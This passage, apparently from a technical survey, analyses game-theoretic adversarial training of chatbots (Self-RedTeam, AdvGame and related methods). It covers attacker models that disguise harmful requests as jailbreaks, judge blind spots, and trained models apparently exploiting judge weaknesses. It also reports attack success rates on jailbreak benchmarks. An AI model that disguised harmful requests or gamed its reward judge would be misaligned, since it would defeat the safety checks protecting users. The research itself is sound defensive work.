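Real training will change the proportions of the remaining responses. A defender that learns to refuse harmful requests will probably also stop giving some of the dangerous answers that the judge would have missed, so the result would be better than the table suggests. But the attacker in the game gets no reward for a dangerous answer that the judge passes, so it has no reason to look for the ones that remain, while a real attacker does. Because the theorems promise safety on every prompt, a single such answer makes that promise false in practice.

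Liu and colleagues reply that their gains also hold under other judges. A defender trained with Qwen3Guard beat one trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 safety measures, even when WildGuard was the scorer. Attack success also fell when the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o judged attacks that adapt to the model, and on benchmarks that Liu and colleagues describe as using predefined labels instead of a guard model.

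This is good evidence that the improvement is real, but it can't rule out blind spots that the judges share, which a guarantee must also exclude. Maple and colleagues try to limit the problem by keeping their judge's models and prompts secret, so that developers can't tune a system to the judge instead of to the safety standard. Training against a judge tunes a system in exactly this way, so the final test should at least use a different judge.

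### Rewarding the attacker for something else

Even with a perfect judge, the game's designers must still decide what to reward the attacker for. In AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, the defender should comply with benign requests and deflect harmful ones. Deflecting means engaging with the subject and offering related safe information without giving what the user asked for. Paulus and colleagues reject zero-sum rewards because the attacker could win too easily by provoking gibberish. They argue that training would then fail to come close to the equilibrium and the defender would not become robust.

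The solution is to reward the attacker when the defender responds to a harmful request as it should to a benign one, or to a benign request as it should to a harmful one. The table shows which outcomes are good (+) and bad (−) for each player.

| Request and response | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, defender deflects | + | − | − |
| Harmful, defender complies | − | + | + |
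| Harmful, gibberish | − | + | − |
| Benign, defender complies | + | − | − |
| Benign, defender deflects | − | + | + |
| Benign, gibberish | − | + | − |

The AdvGame attacker therefore does best by making a harmful request look benign or a benign one look harmful. A separate check stops it from changing the request's intent by always ranking a prompt that does so below one that doesn't.

AdvGame's judge compares two responses side by side and picks the better one, instead of assigning fixed rewards to outcomes. AdvGame uses comparisons because language models are better at comparing responses than at scoring them consistently. To train the attacker, the judge compares two prompts by the responses they drew from the defender.

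The judge's instructions matter as much as the game's structure. Under the published template, a plain refusal of a harmful request scores 3 to 5 out of 10, a response "leaking minor operational details while staying informative" scores 6 or 7, and responses that deflect fully score highest. A defender that can always deflect fully gains nothing by leaking, but one that can only refuse or give a slightly leaky answer scores higher with the leak, although many people would consider the refusal safer.

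### An attacker with other aims

A game that isn't zero-sum is called general-sum. Its equilibrium may give the defender a good payoff against the attacker in the game but a very bad one against a different attacker. In this invented example, a company can deploy one of two chatbots. Chatbot A resists disguised harmful requests well, but outputs gibberish when given certain strange strings of text. Chatbot B resists disguised requests less well but handles the strings better. The first number in each cell is how many of 10 messages the chatbot handles properly. The second is the attacker's payoff, which is how many harmful requests the chatbot complies with.

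| | Disguised requests | Strange strings |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Chatbot B | 6, 4 | 6, 0 |

An attacker who wants harmful answers always prefers disguised requests, since it gains nothing from the strings. The company's best response is chatbot A. This pair is the only equilibrium, and it gives the company a payoff of 8.

Suppose a competitor just wants the service to fail. It sends the strange strings, and chatbot A handles none of the 10 messages properly. The company could have guaranteed 6 by deploying chatbot B, its equilibrium choice if the game were zero-sum. By following the equilibrium of the general-sum game instead, it gave up that guarantee to handle two more messages properly against one type of attacker.

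AdvGame's choice can still be reasonable. Someone looking for help with a weapon has little use for gibberish, so AdvGame's attacker may resemble the people developers worry about most. But anyone who relies on the equilibrium has to defend that assumption about what attackers want, which the zero-sum guarantee doesn't require.

### Why AdvGame's equilibrium is unique on paper

Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium. The argument relies on a common feature of language-model training, a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before training. Each player maximizes

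average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Paulus and colleagues treat a policy as a table with a separate entry for every possible prompt and response. For any one prompt, the average reward is linear in the response probabilities and the penalty is strictly convex, so the reward minus the penalty has a single maximum. The defender's best way to answer a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it, so the researchers can solve for the defender first, one prompt at a time, and then solve for the attacker against that defender in the same way. Each step has one solution, so the pair of policies is unique.

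The penalty also removes the problem of prompts that nobody sends, because it keeps the attacker's probability above zero for every faithful prompt that the reference attacker could write. The defender therefore always has some reason to answer those prompts well.

Changing a neural network's weights to improve one answer also changes others, so its answers can't be set independently like entries in a table. The argument also differs from the training in what the defender knows. The equilibrium defender in the paper's appendix knows the original request and whether it was harmful or benign, while the trained defender sees only the attacker's rewording. Suppose the attacker can express both a poisoner's request and a worried parent's question in the same words about cleaning products. The best response to those words then depends on how often the attacker uses them for each purpose. Solving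 for the defender first therefore no longer works, and the uniqueness of the equilibrium would need a new proof.

### What the reference penalty leaves behind

The penalty has a cost for safety. With the penalty in place, the optimal defender gives response y to prompt x with probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model and R is the defender's reward. The exponential is never zero for a finite reward, so an unsafe response that the reference model could give keeps some probability even at the exact equilibrium.

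How much it keeps depends on the rewards. Suppose 30 percent of the reference model's responses to a prompt are unsafe, and each safe response earns Δ more than each unsafe one. The optimal defender's unsafe share is then

0.3e^(−Δ/β) / (0.3e^(−Δ/β) + 0.7).

Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1. With that value, a reward gap of 1 leaves about 0.002 percent of responses unsafe, and a gap of 0.1 leaves about 14 percent. An attacker who can ask repeatedly is more likely to succeed. At 14 percent, ten independent attempts produce at least one unsafe response 77 percent of the time, and at 0.002 percent, 10,000 independent attempts do so about 18 percent of the time.

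In AdvGame, the gap depends on how consistently the judge prefers the safe response. The paper assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of Δ means that the judge picks the safe response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). With a gap of 1, the judge picks it in 73 percent of comparisons, and with a gap of 0.1, in 52.5 percent. A moderate preference for the safe response is therefore enough to make the remaining risk small, but a very slight one is not.

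The formula magnifies the judge's mistakes too. If the judge picks the unsafe response in 52.5 percent of comparisons, the optimal defender's unsafe share rises from 30 to 54 percent. Developers can reduce the old model's influence only by weakening the penalty, which makes the defender depend more on the judge and magnifies its mistakes further. With the β of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues used, a reward gap of 0.1 in favour of safe responses would leave only 0.002 percent of responses unsafe, but the same gap in favour of unsafe responses would make nearly all of them unsafe.

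### What AdvGame's training achieved

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B as defenders. Qwen's attacker was a separate copy of the same model. Llama's attacker was a version of Llama without its safety training, because the ordinary version refused to write attacks. The judges were larger models, with 32 billion parameters in the Qwen experiments and 70 billion in the Llama experiments. The seeds were plain requests from WildJailbreak, both harmful and benign, and each run lasted at most 1,000 steps or 48 hours on 16 GPUs.

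At each step, the attacker wrote two versions of a seed and the defender answered each version twice. The judge's choices then served as training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected text. The attacker and defender generated text with a running average of their weights from recent steps, which makes training steadier.

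In the final tests, GPT-4o judged whether responses were harmful, replacing the judge used in training. The table gives attack success rates in percent, followed by the share of benign but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered and its score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness. The figures for Self-RedTeam can't be compared with those Liu and colleagues reported, because the judge is different and, for Llama, Paulus and colleagues trained their own Self-RedTeam model with the published code.

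| Test | Qwen original | Qwen Self-RedTeam | Qwen AdvGame | Llama original | Llama Self-RedTeam | Llama AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| "Do Anything Now" attacks | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest attacks | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
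| Benign prompts answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

For Qwen, this is a large gain in safety for a small loss. The Llama defender is also much safer on three of the four tests and more helpful on Arena-Hard, but it still fails on 42 percent of the "Do Anything Now" prompts and refuses 30 percent of the benign prompts that look suspicious. Paulus and colleagues attribute the refusals to the Llama attacker, which they consider too weak to find the harder benign prompts. If so, the payoff did reward answering benign requests, but the defender rarely received the prompts on which that reward would have made a difference.

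These results don't show that general-sum rewards are better than zero-sum ones, because AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in its separate attacker, larger judge and training method. In the ablations, the researchers change one part of the method at a time, but they never switch to zero-sum rewards. The next table shows the results of the ablations on Qwen, again as attack success rates in percent.

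| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Current weights instead of averaged ones | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The fixed attacker still learned to write in the required format but earned no reward for successful attacks. On HarmBench the difference was only 0.4 points, which could easily be noise. On WildJailbreak the defender trained against the fixed attacker failed about twice as often as the one trained against a learning attacker. One possible reason is that the seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so an attacker that improves at disguising them may produce prompts much like those in the test. Wen and colleagues found the opposite in MAGIC, where freezing the attacker lowered attack success on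 WildJailbreak. Together, the two experiments only weakly support the idea that a learning attacker is what makes a defender safe.

The judge and the averaging of weights both mattered more. Without averaging, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though it used the same general-sum rewards as the full method. But averaging doesn't always help. When Paulus and colleagues trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses numerical scores, averaging raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 22.3 to 55.6 percent.

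A rising payoff during training does not necessarily mean that the defender is becoming safer. When the judge scored responses separately, both players earned higher rewards on validation prompts than with the side-by-side judge, but attacks on the resulting defender succeeded three times as often on HarmBench. A judge with 7 billion parameters also gave higher rewards than one with 32 billion. Paulus and colleagues suspect that in both cases the models had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

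## Which equilibria exist for neural networks

Both safety theorems assume a pair of policies that is at equilibrium. Neither their proofs nor the classical minimax theorem shows that the policy classes of real networks contain such a pair. Some games between networks have no equilibrium, and others have one only if the players can choose at random among several networks.

### Why the minimax theorem may not apply to a single network

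Von Neumann's theorem assumes each player can mix its actions in any proportion. Maurice Sion's 1958 extension covers more general games, but it still requires each player's set of strategies to be convex, meaning the set contains every weighted average of its members. The company with two filters had a convex set of strategies only because it could choose between the filters at random.

A network's strategy can be described by its weights or by the function those weights produce. Gidel and colleagues explain that each description breaks a different condition of the theorem. The set of allowed weights is convex if, for example, every weight may take any value between −1 and 1, but the payoff lacks the required shape as a function of the weights. The payoff often has the required shape when it depends on the functions instead. For example, if a defender follows each of two policies half the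 time, its average score is the average of their scores. But the set of functions that a network of fixed size can produce is generally not convex.

A network with one hidden unit shows why. If the unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, the graph of the network's output is a line with at most one bend. The average of two such graphs with bends in different places has two bends, so no network with one hidden unit can produce it. A larger network can produce more bends, but the number is still limited, and an average of several such networks can exceed it.

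### Which player commits first

Suppose a defender network can learn to block attack A or attack B, but is too small to learn both. The defender's payoff is 1 if it blocks the attack and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Network that blocks A | 1 | 0 |
| Network that blocks B | 0 | 1 |

If the developers freeze one network and the attacker can see it, the attacker uses the other attack and always wins. If the attacker had to commit to an attack first, the developers could deploy the network that blocks it and would always win. In symbols,

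max over D of min over A of v(D, A) = 0,

min over A of max over D of v(D, A) = 1.

In both max-min and min-max, the player with the outer optimization commits first, and the other responds. Max-min is the defender's security level. It can never exceed min-max, because responding to a known opponent is at least as good as committing in advance. The two are equal at a Nash equilibrium. Without randomization, they differ in this game, so it has no Nash equilibrium.

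If the developers toss a fair coin for each message to decide which network answers it, they have a 50 percent chance of blocking whichever attack they face. The attacker's best mixture is also half and half, and the chance is 50 percent whichever side moves first, so this is an equilibrium. It gives little protection against repeated attempts, since an attacker who makes five independent tries gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97 percent. The developers must also toss the coin again for each message. If they toss it once and keep the result secret, an attacker who tries A and then B is certain to succeed by the second attempt.

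In deployment, the attacker studies the defender after its developers have finished it, so max-min is the relevant quantity. Gidel and colleagues make the same point about adversarial training, where the attack responds to a finished classifier. They contrast this with games such as poker, in which neither player knows the other's strategy when choosing their own.

Liu and colleagues write the Self-RedTeam objective in the opposite order, with the attacker's minimum outside the defender's maximum. The attacker does send its prompt before the defender answers, but the defender's weights, which determine how it answers every prompt, are fixed before a real-world attacker chooses that prompt.

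The order matters for a network that has to give up some answers to improve others. In the example, the objective as written would give the defender 1, although its security level is 0. The order doesn't matter if the defender can set its answer to each prompt separately, because both quantities then equal the score of the best response to the worst prompt. It also doesn't affect the safety theorem, which assumes an equilibrium.

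(Papers on classifiers usually count the defender's errors instead of its successes, so they write the deployment order as a minimum over classifiers of a maximum over attacks. To compare two papers, it is safer to check which player is on the outside than whether the formula begins with min or max.)

When a defender commits first, knowing that the attacker will respond optimally, it has a best choice under mild conditions. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) proves that one exists for classifiers with a fixed architecture, bounded weights and a continuous loss. The defender's network at this equilibrium is the exact solution to the problem that adversarial training tries to solve. With a suitable loss function, no other network of the same architecture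 classifies more examples correctly under attack.

The existence of a Stackelberg equilibrium doesn't mean that the best network is any good. The game with attacks A and B also has one, and the defender loses every time.

### Games without a pure equilibrium

In a pure equilibrium, each player uses one fixed strategy, such as a single network. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proves that even very simple GANs may have no pure equilibrium. In its example, the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation above 1. The generator can shift and stretch random noise, but its samples can't have a standard deviation above 1. Its best option is to centre its samples on the data and spread them as widely as it can, but they are still less spread out than the data.

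The lack of an equilibrium is easiest to explain with a one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN. In this variant, the discriminator is trained to score real samples higher on average than generated ones, with a limit on how steeply its scores can change. Real samples lie farther from the centre on average than generated ones, so the discriminator's best response is to score each sample by its distance from the centre. The generator can then do better by moving all its samples far to one side, where they score highly, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove similar results for the original GAN and several other variants.

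An equilibrium can exist even when the generator can't match the data. The Wasserstein games have one if the data have a standard deviation below 1 and the generator can only produce samples with a standard deviation of 1 or more. In that equilibrium, the discriminator gives higher scores to samples near the centre, and the generator has already moved its samples as close to the centre as it can. An equilibrium also exists whenever the generator can match the data exactly, but with a finite set of training images, an exact match would mean memorizing them.

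Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested trained GANs. They trained three standard types on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained only the generator for another 10,000. The generator couldn't have improved its payoff at an equilibrium, but in all six cases it quickly did, while its images lost all their quality. The original pairs were therefore not even local equilibria, although a local equilibrium might have existed elsewhere. The test takes little compute, and developers who claim that an attacker and a defender have reached equilibrium could run it on both.

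As an alternative, Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator readjust after the generator moves but penalizes large changes. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes how this gives a Nash equilibrium when the penalty is very strong and a Stackelberg equilibrium when it is very weak.

Classifiers can have the same problem. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study an attacker who can move each input by a small distance. If the attacker isn't penalized for moving inputs, a trivial equilibrium can exist. The attacker pushes every input as far as possible towards the boundary between the two labels, even when this achieves nothing, and the defender can't improve the classifier by moving the boundary.

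If the attacker incurs even a small penalty for each input it moves, or for how far it moves them, no pure equilibrium exists. The attacker then moves only the inputs it can get across the boundary. It moves all the positive examples out of the strip just on the positive side, so any examples left there are negative, and the classifier does best to relabel the strip as negative. This moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

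Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic classifier is robust to every attack. Some classifier may still have the best worst case, as in the theorem of Gao and colleagues, but it won't be a best response to the attack chosen against it. Pinot and colleagues also show that the order of moves always matters in this game. An attack designed to work on every classifier does less damage than one tailored to a particular classifier, so tests that use only ready-made attacks will tend to make a defence look stronger than it is.

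Whether a pure equilibrium exists has to be worked out for each game. Gao and colleagues write that networks with a fixed structure have no Nash equilibria, but this is too sweeping, because a linear classifier is a one-layer network, and Balcan and colleagues found a unique pure equilibrium in their game with linear classifiers.

### Choosing among several networks at random

Pinot and colleagues also prove that randomization can improve any deterministic classifier in their game. Their method finds the best attack on the classifier, finds the classifier that does best against that attack, and chooses between the two classifiers at random for each input. An attack that works on one classifier then tends to fail on the other.

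On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Pinot and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier for 80 percent of inputs and a second classifier for the rest. The mixture labelled 55 percent of images correctly under attack, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83 to 80 percent. The attacks took the exact mixture into account, which matters because Sharad and Karame (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, had found that randomized defences could stop attackers with limited knowledge but not those who knew everything about the defence. Pinot and colleagues don't prove a minimum accuracy for the trained mixture, so a better attack could lower the 55 percent.

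Their results leave open whether an equilibrium exists when both players randomize. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, answer this with a theorem and a small example. In the example, half of the inputs are at 0 and are labeled negative. A quarter are at −1 and a quarter are at +1, and these are labeled positive. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. One classifier labels only inputs to the left of −0.5 as positive, and the other only inputs to the right of +0.5.

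Each classifier alone is wrong on 25 percent of inputs without an attack and on all inputs under attack. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the error rate under attack to 75 percent. The attacker can still fool both classifiers by moving the positive inputs to 0, but it has to move each negative input left or right, and either direction fools only one classifier. If it always moved them right, the defender could switch to the classifier that looks for positives on the left and be wrong on only 50 percent of inputs. The attacker therefore has to choose the direction with a fair coin as well, and the two coin tosses form an equilibrium.

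The theorem shows that once both players can randomize, the order of moves no longer affects the value. It holds for any set of classifiers, including networks of a fixed size, under technical conditions that ordinary networks satisfy. An approximate equilibrium therefore exists for any margin of error, however small. An exact equilibrium may not exist, because for every mixture of classifiers there may be a slightly better one.

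For chatbots, von Neumann's original theorem is enough to prove that an equilibrium exists. A computer stores each weight with limited precision and a chatbot accepts prompts of limited length, so there are finitely many possible networks of a given architecture and finitely many prompts. Some random choice among those networks is therefore an exact equilibrium policy. However, the theorem puts no useful limit on how many networks that choice must include, and developers normally deploy only one. A single language model can randomize when it samples its words, but only in ways that its weights can represent.

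### Fitting a mixture into one network

Gidel and colleagues ask whether one large network can do the work of a mixture of smaller ones. Their theorem gives a qualified yes, and its proof has three steps:

1. **Allow mixtures.** Let each player use any average of the functions, or any mixture of the distributions, that small networks can represent. These sets are convex, so Sion's theorem gives the game a value.
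2. **Make the mixtures finite.** Draw small networks at random from an equilibrium mixture. With enough draws, their plain average does almost as well as the full mixture against every small opponent. The number needed grows in proportion to the opponent's number of parameters and to 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error.
3. **Combine the small networks.** To average functions, put the small networks side by side inside a wider one and average their outputs in the last layer. To mix distributions, use the random input as a selector. If it lies between 0 and 1, for instance, the first half of that range can activate one small network and the second half another.

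The result is a pair of large networks at an approximate equilibrium against small opponents. The payoff one large network guarantees against every small opponent is within ε of the most any small opponent can get against the other large network. When the players mix distributions, a further error arises, which shrinks as the allowed weights grow. This is consistent with the negative results for GANs, because a Nash equilibrium has to hold against opponents of the same size.

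The large networks have to be enormous. If they have p parameters each, the theorem covers opponents with roughly

q = (ε / 2D) × √(p / ln(4√p / ε))

parameters, where D is the range of the payoff. This version sets two other constants to 1, a bound on the weights and a bound on how quickly the payoff changes with them. Suppose the payoff is the probability of blocking an attack, so that D is 1, and the allowed error is 0.1. A network with 14 billion parameters, the size of the largest model that Liu and colleagues trained, is then covered against opponents with about 1,500 parameters. To be covered against opponents with 14 billion, it would need more than 10²⁴. The formula gives a size that is sufficient, not one that is necessary, so real networks may do much better. But the theorem provides almost no support for a claim about two language models of equal size.

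The theorem also assumes that the payoff is bilinear in the players' functions or distributions, meaning that it is linear in each when the other is fixed. The Wasserstein GAN satisfies this condition, but the original GAN doesn't because its payoff contains logarithms. The basic game between a chatbot and an attacker satisfies it when the judge is fixed, because the payoff is the average of the judge's scores, weighted by the probability of each prompt and of each response to it.

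The third step is harder to carry over to language models. It relies on fully connected networks, and for distributions it requires a single random number as input. A language model turns its last layer's outputs into probabilities with a nonlinear formula, so averaging those outputs isn't the same as averaging the probabilities. Another construction would probably work, but the proof doesn't include one.

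Gidel and colleagues tried the idea on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their troops among battlefields and each tries to win as many battlefields as possible. They used three battlefields and two networks with four hidden layers of 16 units. Over 40 runs, the average advantage a best-responding opponent could gain shrank during training. The trained network learned to avoid splitting its troops evenly or placing nearly all of them on one battlefield, since both strategies are easy to beat. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single pair of small networks in a much simpler game than conversation.

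### A useless defender can also be at equilibrium

A game may have several equilibria, and the minimax theorem holds whether or not the defender is useful. La Malfa and colleagues describe two extreme equilibria in the basic Self-RedTeam game. The attacker in this game can choose to send only malicious prompts, and the defender can't score higher on those than the 0 it gets for refusing.

At one extreme, the defender refuses everything. The attacker can't push the defender's score below 0, and the defender can't raise it above 0 while the attacker sends only malicious prompts. At the other extreme, the defender is what La Malfa and colleagues call an oracle, which gives the best possible response to every prompt. It answers harmless questions as helpfully as it can and scores 0 on malicious prompts. The attacker still does best to send only malicious prompts, so the score is again 0.

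La Malfa and colleagues present these as the lower and upper ends of the defender's payoff, but both defenders get the same payoff at equilibrium, because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff. The oracle gets a higher payoff only on prompts that the attacker never sends, so a developer who looks only at the equilibrium payoff can't tell whether the chatbot has become useless.

The subgame-perfect condition that Wen and colleagues use rules out constant refusal because it requires the defender to give the best response to harmless prompts too. Self-RedTeam's training also discourages constant refusal by including benign requests, and the trained models still answered nearly all the benign test prompts. So although the always-refuse equilibrium is a serious gap in the theorem, it apparently did not arise in the trained models.

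### One network in both roles

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and defender share weights, so an update to one generally changes the other too.

La Malfa and colleagues analyse this through the gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights. The two roles have exactly opposite objectives, so if both used the full gradient, their updates would cancel. Training instead credits each role only for the text that it wrote. The combined update is the average of

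r × (gradient of log-probability of the response − gradient of log-probability of the attack),

where r is the defender's score. If the defender resists an attack and r is positive, the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds and r is negative, the update makes the attack more likely and the unsafe response less likely.

Each change makes sense for its own role, and two separate networks would make the same changes, but here both act on the same weights. To a first approximation, the side effect of a defender update on the attacker is proportional to the inner product of their gradients. The inner product is positive when the gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model therefore settles into "self-consistency", in which it avoids writing attacks that it can already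 resist and never explores the worst ones.

This shows that interference is possible, but experiments are needed to measure how large it is. The instructions specify which role the model is playing, so a large network may be able to keep the roles mostly separate.

La Malfa and colleagues therefore propose Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. It freezes the original model and trains two adapters (small sets of additional weights), one for the attacker and one for the defender. For their 14-billion-parameter model, each adapter adds about 250 million parameters. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes with WildGuard as the judge, as Liu and colleagues did.

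Each attacker got 100 harmful requests to disguise, and GPT-5.4 judged the results. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first against the original model and then against the defender trained with the other method.

| Attacker | Against the original model | Against the other method's defender |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, shared weights | 18 | 6 |
| 3B, separate adapters | 35 | 17 |
| 7B, shared weights | 9 | 6 |
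| 7B, separate adapters | 24 | 18 |

The attackers with separate adapters were clearly stronger. Part of the difference at 3B arose because the attacker with shared weights often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of an attack, according to GPT-5.4's analysis of the transcripts. At 7B it usually wrote a proper attack, but a shorter and more obvious one. Its attacks averaged 90 tokens, compared with 251 for the attacker with its own adapter.

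The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because Self-RedTeam updated every weight in the model, while the new method updated only the adapters. To isolate it, one would have to train two full models, or make both roles share one adapter, and keep everything else the same.

A stronger attacker helps the developers only if it produces a safer defender. The next table gives attack success rates against the trained defenders, in percent. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded far more often in these tests than in those by Liu and colleagues, so the figures are best compared only with each other.

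| Attack | 3B shared | 3B separate | 7B shared | 7B separate | 14B shared | 14B separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 23.4 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| WildGuardTest, undisguised | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 88.5 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 70.6 |
| "Do Anything Now" | 60.3 | 32.0 | 42.3 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 44.6 |
| HarmBench | 15.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

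Separate adapters produced a safer defender than shared weights on all five tests at 3B. At 7B, each method did better on two tests and they tied on the fifth. At 14B, shared weights did better on four of the five. Matching full training with so few new parameters is still an achievement, but the adapters were sometimes unstable. One 7B run with a larger adapter collapsed between steps 50 and 100, after which every WildJailbreak attack succeeded.

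The 7B results are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. The attacker with its own adapter succeeded against the original model more than twice as often as the attacker with shared weights, yet the defender that trained against it was no safer overall.

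## What safety against a limited attacker says about other attackers

An equilibrium guarantee covers only the attackers in the game, and developers always leave some out. The equilibrium of this smaller game can give a poor defence in the full one, and adding some of the missing attacks can make the defence worse.

### How a smaller game can favour the worse defender

Suppose developers must choose between two defenders, D1 and D2, and know of two attacks, a1 and a2. A third attack, a3, exists but is missing from their game. The table shows invented probabilities that each attack succeeds.

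| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| D2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

In the game with only a1 and a2, D1 does better against both attacks, so it is the equilibrium choice and the attacker succeeds 20 percent of the time. When a3 is added, it is the attacker's best option against either defender, and the developers do best with D2, which limits the attacker's success rate to 35 percent. Choosing between the defenders at random doesn't help, because any chance of using D1 makes a3 more likely to succeed.

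An attacker who discovers a3 gets past D1 90 percent of the time. Training against a1 and a2 does nothing to discourage this, because even the smallest gain on those two attacks outweighs any loss against a3.

Adding an attack to the game can also make the defence worse. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which one player has two actions and the other has four. Here the first player is a defender with two filters, the second is an attacker with four attacks, and each payoff is the number of attacks blocked out of 10.

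| | Attack w | Attack x | Attack y | Attack z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Filter B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the defender's best strategy is to use filter B with probability 8/9, which blocks at least 5.3 attacks in 10 on average. If the developers include only w and x, any probability of 5/8 or more is an equilibrium choice and blocks at least 3.75 in 10 in the full game. If they then add y, the only equilibrium probability is 6/11, which blocks 3.3 in 10 when the attacker uses z. Filter A is better against y, so adding y shifts the defender towards filter A, but filter A does worst against z, which the developers left out.

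Giving the defender more options can do similar damage. Suppose the game includes only filter B and attack y. The defender has to use filter B, which blocks at least 5 in 10 attacks of any kind. If the developers add filter A, the defender switches to it because it blocks 8 in 10 y attacks, but it blocks no z attacks. A larger defender network might become less safe in the same way, by using its extra capacity to exploit the weaknesses of the attacker it trains against.

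Waugh and colleagues also prove that giving the defender more options never lowers its security level if the attacker in the game is unrestricted. In that case, the defender's equilibrium policy is the best available against the worst possible attack, and adding policies to choose from can't make the best one worse.

### Evidence from poker

Poker researchers have studied this problem closely, because for years they could solve only simplified versions of the game, called abstractions. These treat similar hands as identical or allow only a few bet sizes. Researchers found an equilibrium of the abstract game and used it to play real poker. The team that solved the largest abstract game usually won the annual computer competition, which suggested that finer abstractions produce stronger strategies.

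Waugh and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em, a game played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. The game is small enough to calculate a strategy's exploitability, which is how far a best-responding opponent can push the player's payoff below the value of the game. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a bet per hand. Players who can't see everything learn only whether the shared card matches their own.

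| What the player can tell apart | What the opponent can tell apart | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | 0 |
| Jacks, queens and kings | Everything | 55 |
| No private cards | Everything | 219 |
| Kings from other cards | Kings from other cards | 272 |
| Jacks, queens and kings | Jacks, queens and kings | 360 |
| Everything | Jacks, queens and kings | 491 |

When both players could tell jacks from queens, the resulting strategy was easier to beat than when neither could. In the last row, the player saw everything, and its opponent in the abstract game missed only the exact rank of the shared card when it didn't match the opponent's own. Yet the resulting strategy was more than twice as exploitable as that of a player who couldn't see its own card in the first round but prepared against an unrestricted opponent.

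Even when Waugh and colleagues selected the least exploitable equilibrium in each abstract game, the finer abstraction had an exploitability of 358, compared with 272 for the coarser one. The finer abstraction's worse result therefore can't be explained by the solver happening to find a bad equilibrium when several existed.

Restricting the bets had equally erratic effects. In a version of Leduc with flexible bet sizes, the strategy was exploitable for 238 when both players could only bet everything they had. Adding a bet equal to the pot raised the figure to 373, and adding two more sizes lowered it to 94. Developers who add attack types one at a time could likewise see their defence get worse before it gets better.

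The full game of two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) presented a way to calculate exploitability in it exactly. The results were more encouraging than those from Leduc, since finer abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with all four abstraction methods compared. In practice, a more complete game often leads to a better defence, though no theorem guarantees it.

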